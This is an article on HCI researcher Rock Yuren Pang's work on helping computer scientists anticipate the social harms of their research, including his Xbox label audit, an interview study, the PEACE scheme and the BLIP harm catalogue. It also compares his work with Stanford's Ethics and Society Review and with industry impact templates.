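# Rock Yuren Pang: research on how computer scientists anticipate the harms of their work

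## Education, early projects and the turn to computing ethics

Rock Yuren Pang is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design for them. His best-known work examines why computer scientists rarely anticipate the social harms of what they build, and what tools or institutional support would help them do so. He did his doctoral work at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering with Katharina Reinecke, who studies how people's relationship to technology varies with language, culture and ability. Since 2025 he has also published on large language models (AI models trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) and on AI agents, which take actions over many steps with little human direction.

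In 2020, a group of researchers released Face Depixelizer, a program that turned a low-resolution portrait into a sharp one. It could not recover the original face and instead generated a new one, which tended to be white even when the person in the picture was not. *We come in PEACE*, an Allen School news article about Pang's research, presents the program as a cautionary tale for computer scientists who want to find such problems before release.

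### Training and collaborators

Pang spent four years at Macalester College in Minnesota, where he worked with Shilad Sen, a computer scientist who studies online communities and volunteer-maintained sites such as Wikipedia. At the Allen School, he built Apéritif with Reinecke and the software engineering researcher René Just, and they presented it in 2022 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Apéritif helps scientists preregister a study, which means writing down their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. It also turns the plan into analysis code and a description of the methods.

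Apéritif had nothing to do with ethics, but its central device, the template, reappears in Pang and Reinecke's *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* (2023). They cite Apéritif's templates as one form of "scaffolding", meaning structure and guidance that help a person through an unfamiliar task. They argue that imagining the harms of a technology is a creative task of this sort, and that good examples and templates should make it easier.

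Pang interned twice at Microsoft Research. In 2022 he worked with Allison Koenecke on an audit of labels for video games, and in 2024 he worked with Danielle Bragg and began a literature review of how HCI researchers use language models. An IBM PhD Fellowship has supported his research. In spring 2026 he was a fifth-year doctoral student. DUB, the University of Washington's network of HCI researchers, listed him among its authors at CHI that year, with the university's computer science school as his affiliation.

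Several of his other projects are about how people make sense of data. In *How Do Data Science Workers Communicate Intermediate Results?*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight people who analyse data for a living about how they share unfinished work. They sorted the answers by audience, goal, the material shared, and whether the exchange happens live or by message.

With Chu Li and Jon Froehlich, both at the University of Washington, Pang has worked on accessibility, including a CHI 2025 paper on how people with different disabilities perceive barriers on sidewalks. *AltGeoViz* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive map for blind and low-vision people who use screen readers, which read a display aloud. The map generates a new description whenever the user moves or zooms. Four of the five people who tried it completed the test tasks. A follow-up system, *GeoVisA11y*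 (2026), uses a language model to answer questions about a map. Six screen-reader users and six sighted people took part in its user studies.

### Do gamers in different countries mean the same thing by a label?

Pang's largest early study came from the 2022 internship. Recommendation systems, the software that suggests films, songs or games, often learn from labels that people attach by hand, and those people tend to come from a few countries. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, more than 91% of workers live in the United States or India. A company may still use a system trained on these labels for customers everywhere.

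In *Auditing Cross-Cultural Consistency of Human-Annotated Labels for Recommendation Systems*, Pang, Cenatempo and colleagues (2023) tested whether people in different countries would label the same thing the same way. They presented the results at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Most of the co-authors worked in Microsoft's Xbox division, which gave the team access to players around the world.

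In May and June 2022 the team emailed a survey to Xbox players in 16 countries, in nine languages. Respondents selected which of 11 popular games they had played in the past year and said whether each of 28 labels, such as "action" or "cozy", fitted those games. The team received 5,174 responses with complete demographic information. American men aged 25 to 44 dominated the sample, which is expected for an unpaid survey of people who accept marketing email from Xbox.

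To correct for this, the researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification, a method pollsters also use. They fitted a model that predicts a person's answer from age, gender and country, then weighted the predictions to match the actual mix of Xbox players in each country. They dropped one game and two countries, India and Saudi Arabia, because they had too few responses. This left estimates for 14 countries and 280 game-label pairs.

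They called a pair "inconsistently conceptualized" if the estimated share of players who would apply the label varied enough between countries (a standard deviation above 0.05) and was above one half in some countries and below one half in others. Of the 280 pairs, 55 qualified. The team estimated that 59% of American players would call one action game highly replayable, compared with less than 39% of South Koreans. A majority would have given the game that label in eight countries but not in six others, and no country had a majority that would have called it "zen".

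A fifth of the pairs is a substantial share, though the authors acknowledge that the figure depends on the cutoff. Still, when the team ranked the 28 labels by how well they fit a game, the rankings from any two countries were usually almost identical.

The paper offers two explanations for the disagreements, and neither is very strong. One is culture. The researchers compared each pair of countries on two of Geert Hofstede's six measures of national culture, discomfort with uncertainty and long- or short-term orientation. On the contested labels, countries that differed more on these measures agreed less, with a rank correlation of −0.4. Answers from Mexico and Argentina, which score similarly, had a correlation of 0.8, while those from South Korea and Nigeria, which score very differently, had none. But the researchers had chosen these two measures because they best predicted answers in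 this same survey, so some relationship was to be expected. They decline to draw firm causal conclusions and warn that a country is a crude proxy for a culture.

The other explanation is translation. Some bilingual players had answered in English, and the team matched them with similar compatriots who had answered in the local language. In Poland, those who answered in English were 63 percentage points less likely to say that a certain action game amused them, while in Germany they were 38 points more likely. But these comparisons included only 16 matched players in Poland and 26 in Germany, and the English speakers were volunteers in an Xbox community programme who may differ from other players in ways the survey did not capture. The language of the survey made a significant difference for 36% of the contested labels and 34% of the uncontested ones, so translation can shift answers but explains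 little about why some labels divide countries and others do not.

The practical result is better supported. The team trained one model on labels from American players and another on labels from players everywhere else, then tested both on a worldwide sample that neither had seen. The second model scored 7.7% higher on F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. It did better even for Americans. In the replayability example, the American-trained model predicted about 55% for South Korea and 56% for Nigeria, while the second model predicted 39% and 52%, much closer to what players there had said. Part of that last improvement comes from giving the second model each player's country as an input, which is useless to a model trained on only one country. Still, a firm that hires all its annotators in one country won't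 have this information.

### The ethics seminar

Pang's move towards ethics overlapped with the audit. His first study on anticipating harm, based on interviews, appeared at CHI in April 2023, two months before the audit appeared at FAccT, and the audit cites it. Both projects also emphasize acting early. The audit recommends that companies think about who their annotators are before anyone trains a model.

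According to the Allen School article, Pang had already begun to think about how new technologies can harm society when he enrolled in Reinecke's graduate seminar on computer ethics. There he learned how hard it is for researchers to anticipate those harms, let alone reduce them. He recalled thinking that the question was important, but said, "I also felt overwhelmed and didn't know how to even begin tackling it."

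The article announced a grant, and people tend to tidy up a project's story on such occasions. But the difficulty he describes is specific. He was concerned about the subject and was taking a course on it, but he had no procedure to follow. In much of his later work he tries to supply one. This work includes PEACE, a voluntary support scheme that he and three Allen School professors proposed in 2023, and BLIP, a searchable catalogue of past technology harms.

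### Unanticipated, unintended, undesirable

Pang's papers have not always used the same word for side effects. The discussion goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1936 wrote about the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive social action. He meant outcomes, good or bad, that the person acting did not foresee. His reasons for this failure included ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interest", which means wanting the immediate result so much that one never considers the others.

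Later writers mostly replaced "unanticipated" with the broader term "unintended", often as if the two were synonyms. "Unintended" also covers the many outcomes that people foresee but do not intend. For example, a city that installs cameras to manage traffic may know that it is also making surveillance easier.

Nassim Parvin, who studies the ethics and politics of design, and Anne Pollock, a scholar of science and technology, think that the confusion does damage. In *Unintended by Design* (2020), they describe a conversation that is a composite of several of their own encounters. An enthusiast for "smart cities" explains how a central control room could clear the road for ambulances. His companion raises the risks of mass surveillance and hacking, the environmental impact of all the sensors, and the long wait the patient may still face at the hospital. "Sure," he replies. "There are always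 unintended consequences." The phrase lets him act as though nobody could have foreseen these problems, even though she has just listed them.

Parvin and Pollock object that calling a harm "unintended" makes it sound unanticipated, and therefore blameless. Designers can then acknowledge a foreseeable harm while leaving it to ethics boards or policymakers. Parvin and Pollock draw on the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who argued in 2015 that policymakers often know about the potential harm and proceed anyway. In his view, analysts who speak of unintended consequences avoid the harder question of why policymakers do so.

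Parvin and Pollock's composite anecdote can show how the excuse works but not how common it is, and they do not try to measure that. They also concede that the term lets critics raise a problem without assigning blame. This matters to someone who wants busy scientists to talk openly about what their own research might do.

Pang and his co-authors knew of the objection from the start. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), the interview study, quotes Parvin and Pollock at some length but keeps the word "unintended". It defines the term broadly to include consequences that researchers "may not have addressed but could have foreseen", so the definition does not excuse the smart-city enthusiast. However, the definition helps only readers who have seen it, and Pang himself did not use it consistently. In a workshop paper from the same month, Pang and Reinecke define unintended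 consequences as outcomes "not intended or foreseen at the time of development", which is close to Merton's original idea and excludes the cases that worry Parvin and Pollock.

A few months later, Pang, Grossman and colleagues (2023) used "undesirable" in the title of *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations*, although "unintended" still appears in the text. In *BLIP*, Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) define undesirable consequences as negative consequences of digital technology that affect society, and say they chose the term to emphasise adverse effects. They quote Parvin and Pollock elsewhere in the paper but do not give the objection as their reason. The new term still avoids the objection because it does not refer to anyone's intentions.

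| Term | Did the makers foresee it? | Did they aim at it? | Good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated | No | No | Either |
| Unintended, as Do and colleagues define it | Yes or no | No | Either |
| Undesirable | Yes or no | Usually not | Bad |

The term "undesirable" leaves open who gets to decide what counts as undesirable. Do and colleagues had already noted that the same consequence often affects different parts of a population differently. A traffic camera, for example, may reassure one resident and frighten another. A change of vocabulary also cannot settle Parvin and Pollock's larger complaint that engineers build things and leave the ethics to somebody else.

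## Interviews with computer scientists, and the support scheme that followed

In their first study of the subject, Pang and three colleagues asked computer scientists whether they think ahead about the side effects of their research, and what stops them if they don't. Kimberly Do, then a visiting undergraduate researcher at the University of Washington, contributed equally with Pang. The other co-authors were Reinecke and Jiachen Jiang of Microsoft.

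Do and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 10 North American research universities. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly on AI, and the rest worked in areas such as security, robotics, augmented reality and accessibility. The team chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public.

Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and followed a list of topics, with room for follow-up questions. To keep people from feeling accused, the interviewers began by explaining that the topic was fairly new to computer science, and they asked about habits in each person's lab and field as well as their own. Two researchers then separately labelled passages in a few transcripts. The team agreed on a common set of labels, applied it to all 20 interviews and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

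All 20 interviewees said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but according to Do and colleagues, none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

Eighteen interviewees had seen their own research have unintended consequences after testing or release. One had put a prototype online, expecting little interest, and the public submitted more than a million inputs meant to make it fail. The researcher spent nights debugging, answered critics on Twitter and eventually issued a disclaimer. Another changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the project.

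The computer scientists interviewed had no routine for anticipating the harms of their work, though one doctoral student recalled an adviser who had turned down an idea because people could misuse it. Concerns came up in lab meetings if somebody happened to raise them. Otherwise, researchers considered possible harms when they had to fill in a form, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement.

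### Whose job is it?

Many interviewees had reasons for thinking the task was somebody else's job or did not apply to them. Do and colleagues call this "unintentional" deflection of responsibility and describe four versions of it.

Some researchers leave it to others to consider the harms of their work. One interviewee described colleagues who expect policymakers to handle the broader effects of research. Within labs, students assumed their advisers would spot any problems, while several professors assumed ethics courses had prepared their students to spot them.

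Others trust their good intentions. One professor said that because their work aimed to reduce an existing problem, worrying about its negative consequences made little sense. Accessibility overlays, which the Allen School article on Pang's research mentions, are a counterexample. Companies sell these automated tools as a way to make websites easier for disabled people to use, but in 2021 web developers and accessibility experts signed an open letter against them because they could make a site unusable for people with screen readers.

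Other interviewees thought their prototypes were too obscure or unfinished to do much damage, but nobody could say at what stage a project would need scrutiny. This surprised Do and colleagues because they had recruited people in applied fields, and all 20 had some experience working with industry.

Finally, several relied on their institutional review board (IRB), the US university committee that reviews risks to people who take part in a study. One doctoral student said, "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically." But Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that, under US federal rules, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For example, a board may ask how a team protects the volunteers who test a face-recognition system, but not what a police force might do with the finished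 product. Many boards will not review a project if it involves no human participants.

This confusion is common outside the interview study too. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues asked grant applicants to describe their projects' risks to society, and 14 of the 35 statements they analysed raised IRB matters such as consent and data security. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), Deng, Barocas and Vaughan interviewed 25 industry researchers. All but two, including some who worked on responsible AI, confused the social impact of research with research integrity or the welfare of participants.

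### No method and no time

Even researchers who accepted the responsibility often didn't know how to begin. They asked for guidelines, checklists and examples of papers that had handled the problem well. None reported using existing tools, such as the Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech, which are decks of prompts for imagining how a technology might affect society.

The statements that conferences and funders require gave researchers little help. Interviewees said that researchers treat conference statements as a formality and write them after the work is finished. In grant applications, they have an incentive to describe only the benefits. When researchers discover a problem after publication, they may have no practical way to report it. Two interviewees said that they could not update their papers without retracting them or adding substantial new work. Other researchers therefore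 can't easily learn from their mistakes.

Interviewees also wanted to work with people from different backgrounds. One associate professor said that a past project had produced something users found "deeply offensive", and she blamed this on her team's lack of diversity. She has since worked with more varied teams and involved users in the design.

The other large barrier was the pressure to publish. Careers depend on papers, and stopping to think about consequences delays publication. A full professor said junior faculty do not have "enough oxygen to think about these issues".

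Some of these barriers match Merton's five causes of unanticipated consequences. He listed ignorance, error, the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values (people feel that their values require an action whatever its consequences) and self-defeating prophecies (a prediction changes the situation and so does not come true).

Do and colleagues find ignorance in the researchers' lack of know-how, and immediacy of interest in the rush to publish or finish a degree. They do not discuss how Merton's other three causes apply, although the faith in good intentions looks a lot like his "basic values". Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, a collection of past cases can help researchers who don't know what might go wrong, but it won't do much for those who know and have a deadline to meet.

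### How far to trust 20 interviews

The weakest finding is that all the interviewees considered the topic important. The researchers wrote in their recruitment email that they wanted to help computer scientists anticipate unintended consequences, so those who agreed to take part may have cared more than most. Also, few people would tell an interviewer that the harms of their work do not matter. Do and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such bias and advise taking this result "with a grain of salt".

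The admissions of neglect are more believable, because they make the speakers look worse. Still, the figure of ten out of 20 does not show how common neglect is among computer scientists in general. The sample contained only applied researchers at large North American universities, and the team selected them for variety, not to represent the field.

The interviewees' explanations also need to be treated with some caution. Lack of time is an easy excuse for not doing almost anything, and researchers can't learn from an interview whether people with an extra free week would spend it thinking about social harm. The study is most useful for identifying the barriers a support scheme would have to address, but finding out whether removing them changes anyone's behaviour requires a trial.

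### PEACE

Pang and Reinecke proposed such a scheme later in 2023 with two other Allen School professors: Dan Grossman, the school's vice director, and Tadayoshi Kohno, who studies computer security. Their paper *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* calls the scheme PEACE, for Proactively Exploring and Addressing Consequences and Ethics.

They set out four principles. Support should reach every subfield of computer science. It should begin when a team is defining its research problem, since people become attached to an idea once they have worked on it. Researchers should reconsider possible harms regularly as the project changes. And everyone on the team should take part, from undergraduates to the professor in charge, so that students and advisers stop leaving it to each other.

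The first principle is partly a complaint about the attention paid to AI. Pang and colleagues argue that "pointing our fingers at AI" may encourage researchers in other fields to see ethics as someone else's problem. They cite harms in virtual reality, sensing, touch-based interfaces, social networks and accessibility, which show that other fields have problems of their own. The interviews don't establish whether the focus on AI makes other researchers complacent, because people in many subfields deflected responsibility, including some who worked on AI.

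Most parts of PEACE answer a barrier that the interviewees had described.

| What interviewees described | What PEACE offers |
|---|---|
| Little knowledge of past harms, and a belief that one's own work is harmless | Case studies from all subfields, including how people dealt with the harm |
| No method for thinking ahead | Brainstorming resources, such as the Tarot Cards of Tech and a guided analysis of whom a technology could affect |
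| Chance conversations with no follow-up | A PEACE Report, in which the team records possible consequences and ways to address them |
| Mistaken reliance on IRBs, and few collaborators from other fields | An ethics board with experts in law, bioethics, gender studies and other subjects |
| Pressure to publish | Prizes for thoughtful reports, and encouragement to include them in annual reviews |

The PEACE Report borrows from preregistration, the practice that Pang's earlier Apéritif system supports. Researchers can update the report as a project develops and attach it to a paper or grant application. They can also choose to discuss it with the ethics board, whose members offer advice rather than judge the project. Reinecke told the Allen School that the aim is to help researchers anticipate risks, not to tell them to avoid risky work.

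The scheme is best suited to addressing a lack of knowledge. It does less to counter the pressure to publish, because a prize for the best report is a small reward compared with another paper. Pang and colleagues describe their approach as "more carrot than stick". They planned to include PEACE in seminars for new students and learning sessions for faculty, but a busy researcher could still ignore it.

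The US National Science Foundation supported the project with a five-year grant, award 2315937, from its Ethical and Responsible Research programme. The team planned to test PEACE within the Allen School, which had more than 90 faculty members, then offer it to other parts of the university and turn the results into guidelines for other institutions and companies. In 2023, Pang and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know whether the scheme would give researchers enough support, how many would adopt it, or whether it would work elsewhere if it succeeded at the Allen School.

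### Should ethics review be voluntary?

Stanford University introduced a fairly mild requirement by making its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) a condition of funding from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants write a short statement about their project's risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the wider world. They must also explain how they will reduce those risks and what this means for the design of the research.

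In the version Bernstein and colleagues describe, HAI first chose, on merit, the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, whose fields ranged from anthropology to medicine, then read each one and sent comments. If the panel had concerns, it asked the researchers to respond. HAI released the money only when the process was complete. The panel could recommend against funding, but HAI made the final decision.

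In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 teams for a response. It eventually supported them all. One team wanted to build AI tutors and measure their success partly by how long students stayed engaged. The panel pointed out that the software might learn to focus on students likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. It also asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups of students.

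In another case, a team was developing a way to sense stress at work, and both the researchers and the panel saw that oppressive employers or governments could use it for surveillance. After a meeting and a further exchange, the researchers agreed to explain the system's privacy protections in all their papers on it. This outcome was less convincing, because the explanations might influence other engineers but would not stop an employer from leaving the protections out.

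The best argument for making review compulsory is that it reaches people who think they do not need it. A researcher who trusts in good intentions has no reason to open an optional PEACE Report. At Stanford, panel members raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers on those projects, and 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel said they would go through the process again only if required. They would presumably skip a voluntary scheme. But the panel was least worried about their projects, and everyone who had gone through further rounds said they would do so again voluntarily.

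Voluntary support, however, makes it easier to be honest about risks. When money depends on a statement, applicants have a reason to play them down. Early applicants at Stanford named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely, so the organisers began requiring a plan for reducing each risk. Someone who writes a PEACE Report for their own use has much less reason to play down the risks. PEACE is also meant to cover student projects, work outside AI and the years after a grant arrives, whereas a funding review covers only projects that apply for the money.

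Compulsory review can turn into bureaucracy, too. One Stanford researcher said that the later rounds felt like "busy work". Bernstein and colleagues admit that panel members tended to act as reviewers when they were supposed to be coaches. Some of the researchers they interviewed, mostly engineers, worried that a panel with the power to reject proposals would block important work over harms that might never happen.

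The early results are encouraging but limited. In the survey, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. However, a third of the lead researchers did not reply, and a few participants had applied to the programme partly because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues had not measured anyone's attitudes beforehand. Four of the 16 researchers they interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One had decided to make privacy the central question of the research.

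The case for a requirement is stronger as a way to get people started. Do and colleagues' interviewees also tended to consider consequences only when a form obliged them to. But a requirement does not teach anyone how to consider consequences well, and Stanford's researchers most consistently asked for more guidance, including examples, training and specific questions instead of a blank page. PEACE's case studies and brainstorming resources would meet that need, so a university could reasonably use both approaches.

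Stanford still runs its review. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) drew on five years of running it to argue, in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, that the NSF should promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking. Stanford HAI's call for *2026 Seed Grants*, worth up to $75,000 each, requires a one-page ESR statement and lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria.

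### The same problem in industry

Do and colleagues interviewed only academics and suggested that company researchers might face different pressures. In the summer of 2023, Deng and colleagues studied company researchers, interviewing 25 people who had worked at 12 technology companies, two of whom had since become professors. They thank Pang for discussions about the work, but they used their own sample and interview questions.

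The researchers found much the same habits in the interviews. Sixteen of the 25 interviewees said they started thinking about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was close. A computational biologist could think of only one possible harm, bioweapons, and expected the government to notice anyone who tried to make them. But while going through a list of questions with the interviewers, the biologist identified ways people could misuse the work by accident.

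Academics often said that their work was too far from any product to hurt anyone. Industry researchers saw products as the main way their work affects society, but often did not know whether or how a product team would use it, in some cases because of confidentiality agreements between teams. Many concluded that the product teams should take responsibility.

Junior researchers also had more to lose by speaking up, a problem that better brainstorming tools will not fix. One worried that minors might misuse a face-swapping system but kept quiet so as not to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns.

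Deng and colleagues nevertheless developed a template with 16 questions about a project's background, intended uses, possible effects and ways to reduce harm. The questions cover accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and harm from using a technology as intended. The 25 researchers helped design the template, along with 16 people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing. One of the 16 reported that assessments at their organisation had improved drastically once researchers knew that managers and executives would read them.

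Fifteen research interns at one large US technology company then had a week to try the template on their own projects. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it. One intern, who had assumed that a tool to assist blind people could have no negative impact, found several possible problems and planned to change the design. Twelve said the template had convinced them, or further convinced them, that they should consider the harms of their research.

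These ratings are interns' opinions after one week. The researchers did not compare the template with any alternative or assess the quality of the answers, partly to protect unpublished projects. All 15 interns would recommend the template to other researchers, but only seven agreed they would use it again themselves. One who hesitated, a machine learning researcher, would gladly fill it in before a meeting where the team would discuss it, but thought it might be too long to do voluntarily.

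## BLIP, a catalogue of past technology harms, and its user tests

Some of the computer scientists in the interview study wanted a list of common problems to check their work against. Pang's next system, BLIP, is such a list. He and Reinecke described the idea behind it in their position paper for a CHI workshop in April 2023, a year before they presented the system.

HCI researchers already had methods for thinking about the effects of a technology. In value sensitive design, a team identifies the people a system would affect, including those who never use it, then works out how each group could gain or lose and where their values conflict. In design fiction, people invent a future in which the technology exists and explore its social and political effects. Pang and Reinecke object that such tools rely on users already knowing enough to anticipate the consequences. For example, one of the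 Envisioning Cards has a question about the challenges a system will meet in other countries. A researcher who has never heard of a product failing abroad may have little to write down.

Earlier experiments on creativity had found that people have more and better ideas when they see examples at the right moment, and that varied examples help them brainstorm. Pang and Reinecke therefore proposed collecting and grouping past incidents so that developers could use them as examples.

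They did not test the proposal in that paper, and the analogy has a weak point. Far-fetched ideas are only a small problem for a designer who is brainstorming, but a researcher with limited time needs to know which harms are likely or serious, and a longer list does not show that.

### From a magazine article to a card

Pang built BLIP with Reinecke, René Just and Sebastin Santy, all at the Allen School. It is a website of cards, each with a short summary of a harm. Users can search the cards, bookmark them, and filter them by technology or by the aspect of life affected. Because researchers had said they had no time to collect cases themselves, the team used language models to produce the cards from published articles.

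The initial version of BLIP covered social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. The team searched four technology magazines (*MIT Technology Review*, *TechCrunch*, *The Verge* and *WIRED*) for keywords such as "chatbot" and "metaverse". The search returned 42,405 articles, about 80% of them from *WIRED*.

Pang and colleagues use "How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism", an article from *MIT Technology Review*, as one example. Colorism is prejudice against people with darker skin. The article begins with Lise, a teenager who had moved from Haiti to Georgia and whose classmates bullied her about her complexion. Social media encouraged her to believe that her skin was the problem.

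An article like this goes through four steps:

1. **Title filter.** A classifier decides from the title alone whether the article is likely to discuss a harm. The team trained it on 1,500 titles that two of the researchers had labelled, and took extra examples of harm from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI. The colorism title is an obvious candidate, while the title of a product announcement usually isn't. This step left 26,628 articles.
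2. **Content filter.** BLIP sends the text to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and asks whether it discusses unintended or undesirable consequences of social media for society. This removes articles with misleading titles, such as "Advertisers Employ Social Media", which describes companies buying advertisements. Only 2,616 articles remained, about 6% of the original number.
3. **Summary.** GPT-3.5 writes a short paragraph about the main harm. In the colorism example, Lise disappears. The summary explains instead that photo filters can lighten people's skin and that recommendation algorithms often favour lighter-skinned people, which can reinforce prejudice. The card links to the original article for anyone who wants the rest.
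4. **Sorting.** GPT-3.5 assigns the summary to one of ten aspects of life, such as politics or the economy. The team adapted these from a longer list in the Tarot Cards of Tech. The colorism summary could go under "Equality & Justice" or, since it mentions mental health, under "Health & Well-being". BLIP allows only one.

The team later added 20 years of papers from CHI and articles on other fields, and by publication BLIP had about 5,700 summaries.

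### How accurate are the cards?

The title filter had an F1 score of about 87%, and the content filter about 90%. One researcher read 50 randomly chosen articles and judged whether each article's summary was accurate, and a second researcher confirmed the decisions. They accepted 42 of the 50 summaries.

This check is the best guide to what a user would see, because the researchers sampled articles that had passed both filters and also marked a summary as wrong if its article discussed no harm. About one in six summaries failed. One said only that voice assistants "will probably make us all look like idiots". Another, about Google's interpreter mode, warned that people would talk to their devices more than to each other, but the article had raised the risk of mistranslation for people with thick accents. The check does not show how many useful articles the filters removed.

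GPT-3.5 was much worse at sorting the articles, choosing the same aspect of life as the researchers for only 38% of 150 articles. Pang and colleagues say that the errors were rarely egregious and mostly occurred when several categories could fit, which is plausible given examples like the colorism article. Still, a user who filters the cards by category will miss many relevant ones filed under other categories.

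These figures are for models from around 2023, and newer ones do better on similar tasks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a prompting approach similar to BLIP's with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They judged its summaries of AI's negative effects to be good for 48 of 50 articles, and its F1 score for sorting harms into seven types was 0.90.

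MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On the same seven types, most of the models matched the experts' agreed labels about as often as the experts had initially matched each other. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, and neither study used BLIP's categories, so the results can't be compared directly with the 38%. But a version of BLIP built today would probably sort its cards far better. Some disagreement would remain, because people disagree too. The two experts' agreement on the severity of harms was only "fair" by the usual standard.

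### Does BLIP help people think of more harms?

Pang and colleagues first tested BLIP on nine researchers, three from each of the original fields. Seven were doctoral students. Each participant listed harms of technologies in their field from memory, then searched the web for more, and finally used BLIP to add any they had not yet mentioned. They had up to 15 minutes for each stage, but everyone ran out of ideas and moved on sooner. In this test, BLIP ran on GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-3.5.

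| Average per participant | Memory | Web search | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harms listed | 6.11 | 3.88 | 7.00 |
| Aspects of life covered | 4.11 | 2.78 | 5.00 |
| Minutes spent | 7.52 | 8.23 | 10.52 |

Most participants began with harms close to their own research and then searched the web for similar ones. One participant, who had written several papers on social media and mental health, first listed loneliness, disturbing images and the effect of retouched photos on teenage girls from memory, then searched and found depression and schizophrenia. With BLIP, the same participant went beyond mental health and added privacy, bots, free speech and the economy.

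BLIP added the most for researchers in virtual reality and the least for those in social media. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because the news has covered social media's harms for years, so researchers in that field could already name many of them.

Participants also spent longer with BLIP. Dividing the average number of harms by the average time gives about 0.67 new harms a minute for BLIP and 0.47 for web search, so BLIP's lead is about 40% per minute, compared with 80% in the raw totals. The extra time partly counts in BLIP's favour, since participants were free to stop and one called the interface "addictive". But they were using it for the first time, in a study, and the novelty might wear off.

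All participants completed the stages in the same order, which could bias the result in either direction. By the time they reached BLIP, they had already listed the most obvious harms and may have been tired, so the test may understate how much BLIP can contribute. But they had also practiced twice, and their earlier answers may have made it easier to see what was missing, which could inflate the result. The first effect seems likely to be larger, because each new harm had to differ from all the previous ones. The researchers would have needed to vary the order to find out, and to try another kind of third stage, such as a plain list of harms, to show that BLIP's design made the difference.

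A bigger problem with the count is that participants using BLIP could read a harm on a card and write it down, while in the memory stage they had to produce ideas themselves. Some of the seven extra harms may therefore have been copied from the cards. But every participant also described at least one case in which a card made them think of something else. After reading that people rely on machines for tasks they could do themselves, one participant recalled changing the way they spoke so that a voice assistant would understand.

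Two of the researchers counted the harms with the order of the conditions scrambled, to reduce bias towards their own system. They counted only distinct, realistic harms and did not rate their importance. The test therefore supports the claim that BLIP widens the range of harms people consider, but it can't show that people noticed the most important ones.

### Trying it on their own projects

Six other doctoral students then used BLIP to look for harms relevant to a project they were working on. Their fields included robotics, computational biology and computer vision, and the team added articles on each field beforehand. The experimenter left while the students browsed so that they would not feel watched. On average, each student browsed for 13.11 minutes and bookmarked 7.67 articles.

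One student was adding users' preferences to a model that processes images and text, and had not thought that this could have bad effects. An article about voice assistants suggested that too much personalisation might reduce creativity, and the student said the team should perhaps think more about the feature. A robotics student found an article on robots and economic inequality and began to imagine a subscription service that would let everyone control robots and receive payment for their work, but admitted that this was "a very naive solution".

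Some bookmarks were about technical limitations rather than harm to society. A student building a heart monitor saved summaries about wrist devices losing accuracy when people move and about heartbeat identification being unreliable outside the laboratory. These warnings are useful, but an engineer would probably have discovered the problems anyway.

In an anonymous survey, four of the six participants agreed that BLIP was useful for considering the consequences of their own project, and all six thought it would be useful to others in their area. Three said they would use it for future projects, and three were neutral. Those who doubted they would use it again saw social harm as tangential to their technical work. The robotics student did not feel qualified to deal with it, and the student building the heart monitor was not sure it was their job. The interview study had found the same deflection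 of responsibility, and it persisted here after participants had just spent 15 minutes finding possible problems with their own projects.

The team recruited participants for both tests through personal connections and university Slack channels. People who know the researchers are likely to be kinder about their system, though the anonymous survey should have reduced this bias a little. The tests also ended before anyone could change a research plan. One student later reported reading their bookmarked articles in detail, and another planned to try BLIP for their next paper. This is encouraging, but Pang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's research changed.

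### What journalists choose to cover

BLIP's cards depend on what the four magazines it draws on choose to cover. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that these magazines write mostly for technically minded readers and may miss harms to other groups. They wanted to add newspapers, as well as sources from outside the United States and in languages other than English.

Allaham and colleagues show how much the reported harms of AI can depend on the choice of outlet. They analysed negative effects reported in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Within the United States, 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets covered malicious use of AI, compared with 36.2% from left-wing ones. Even where the shares were similar, the content could differ. On misuse of AI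 for political ends, right-wing outlets worried about censorship of conservatives and left-wing outlets about far-right propaganda.

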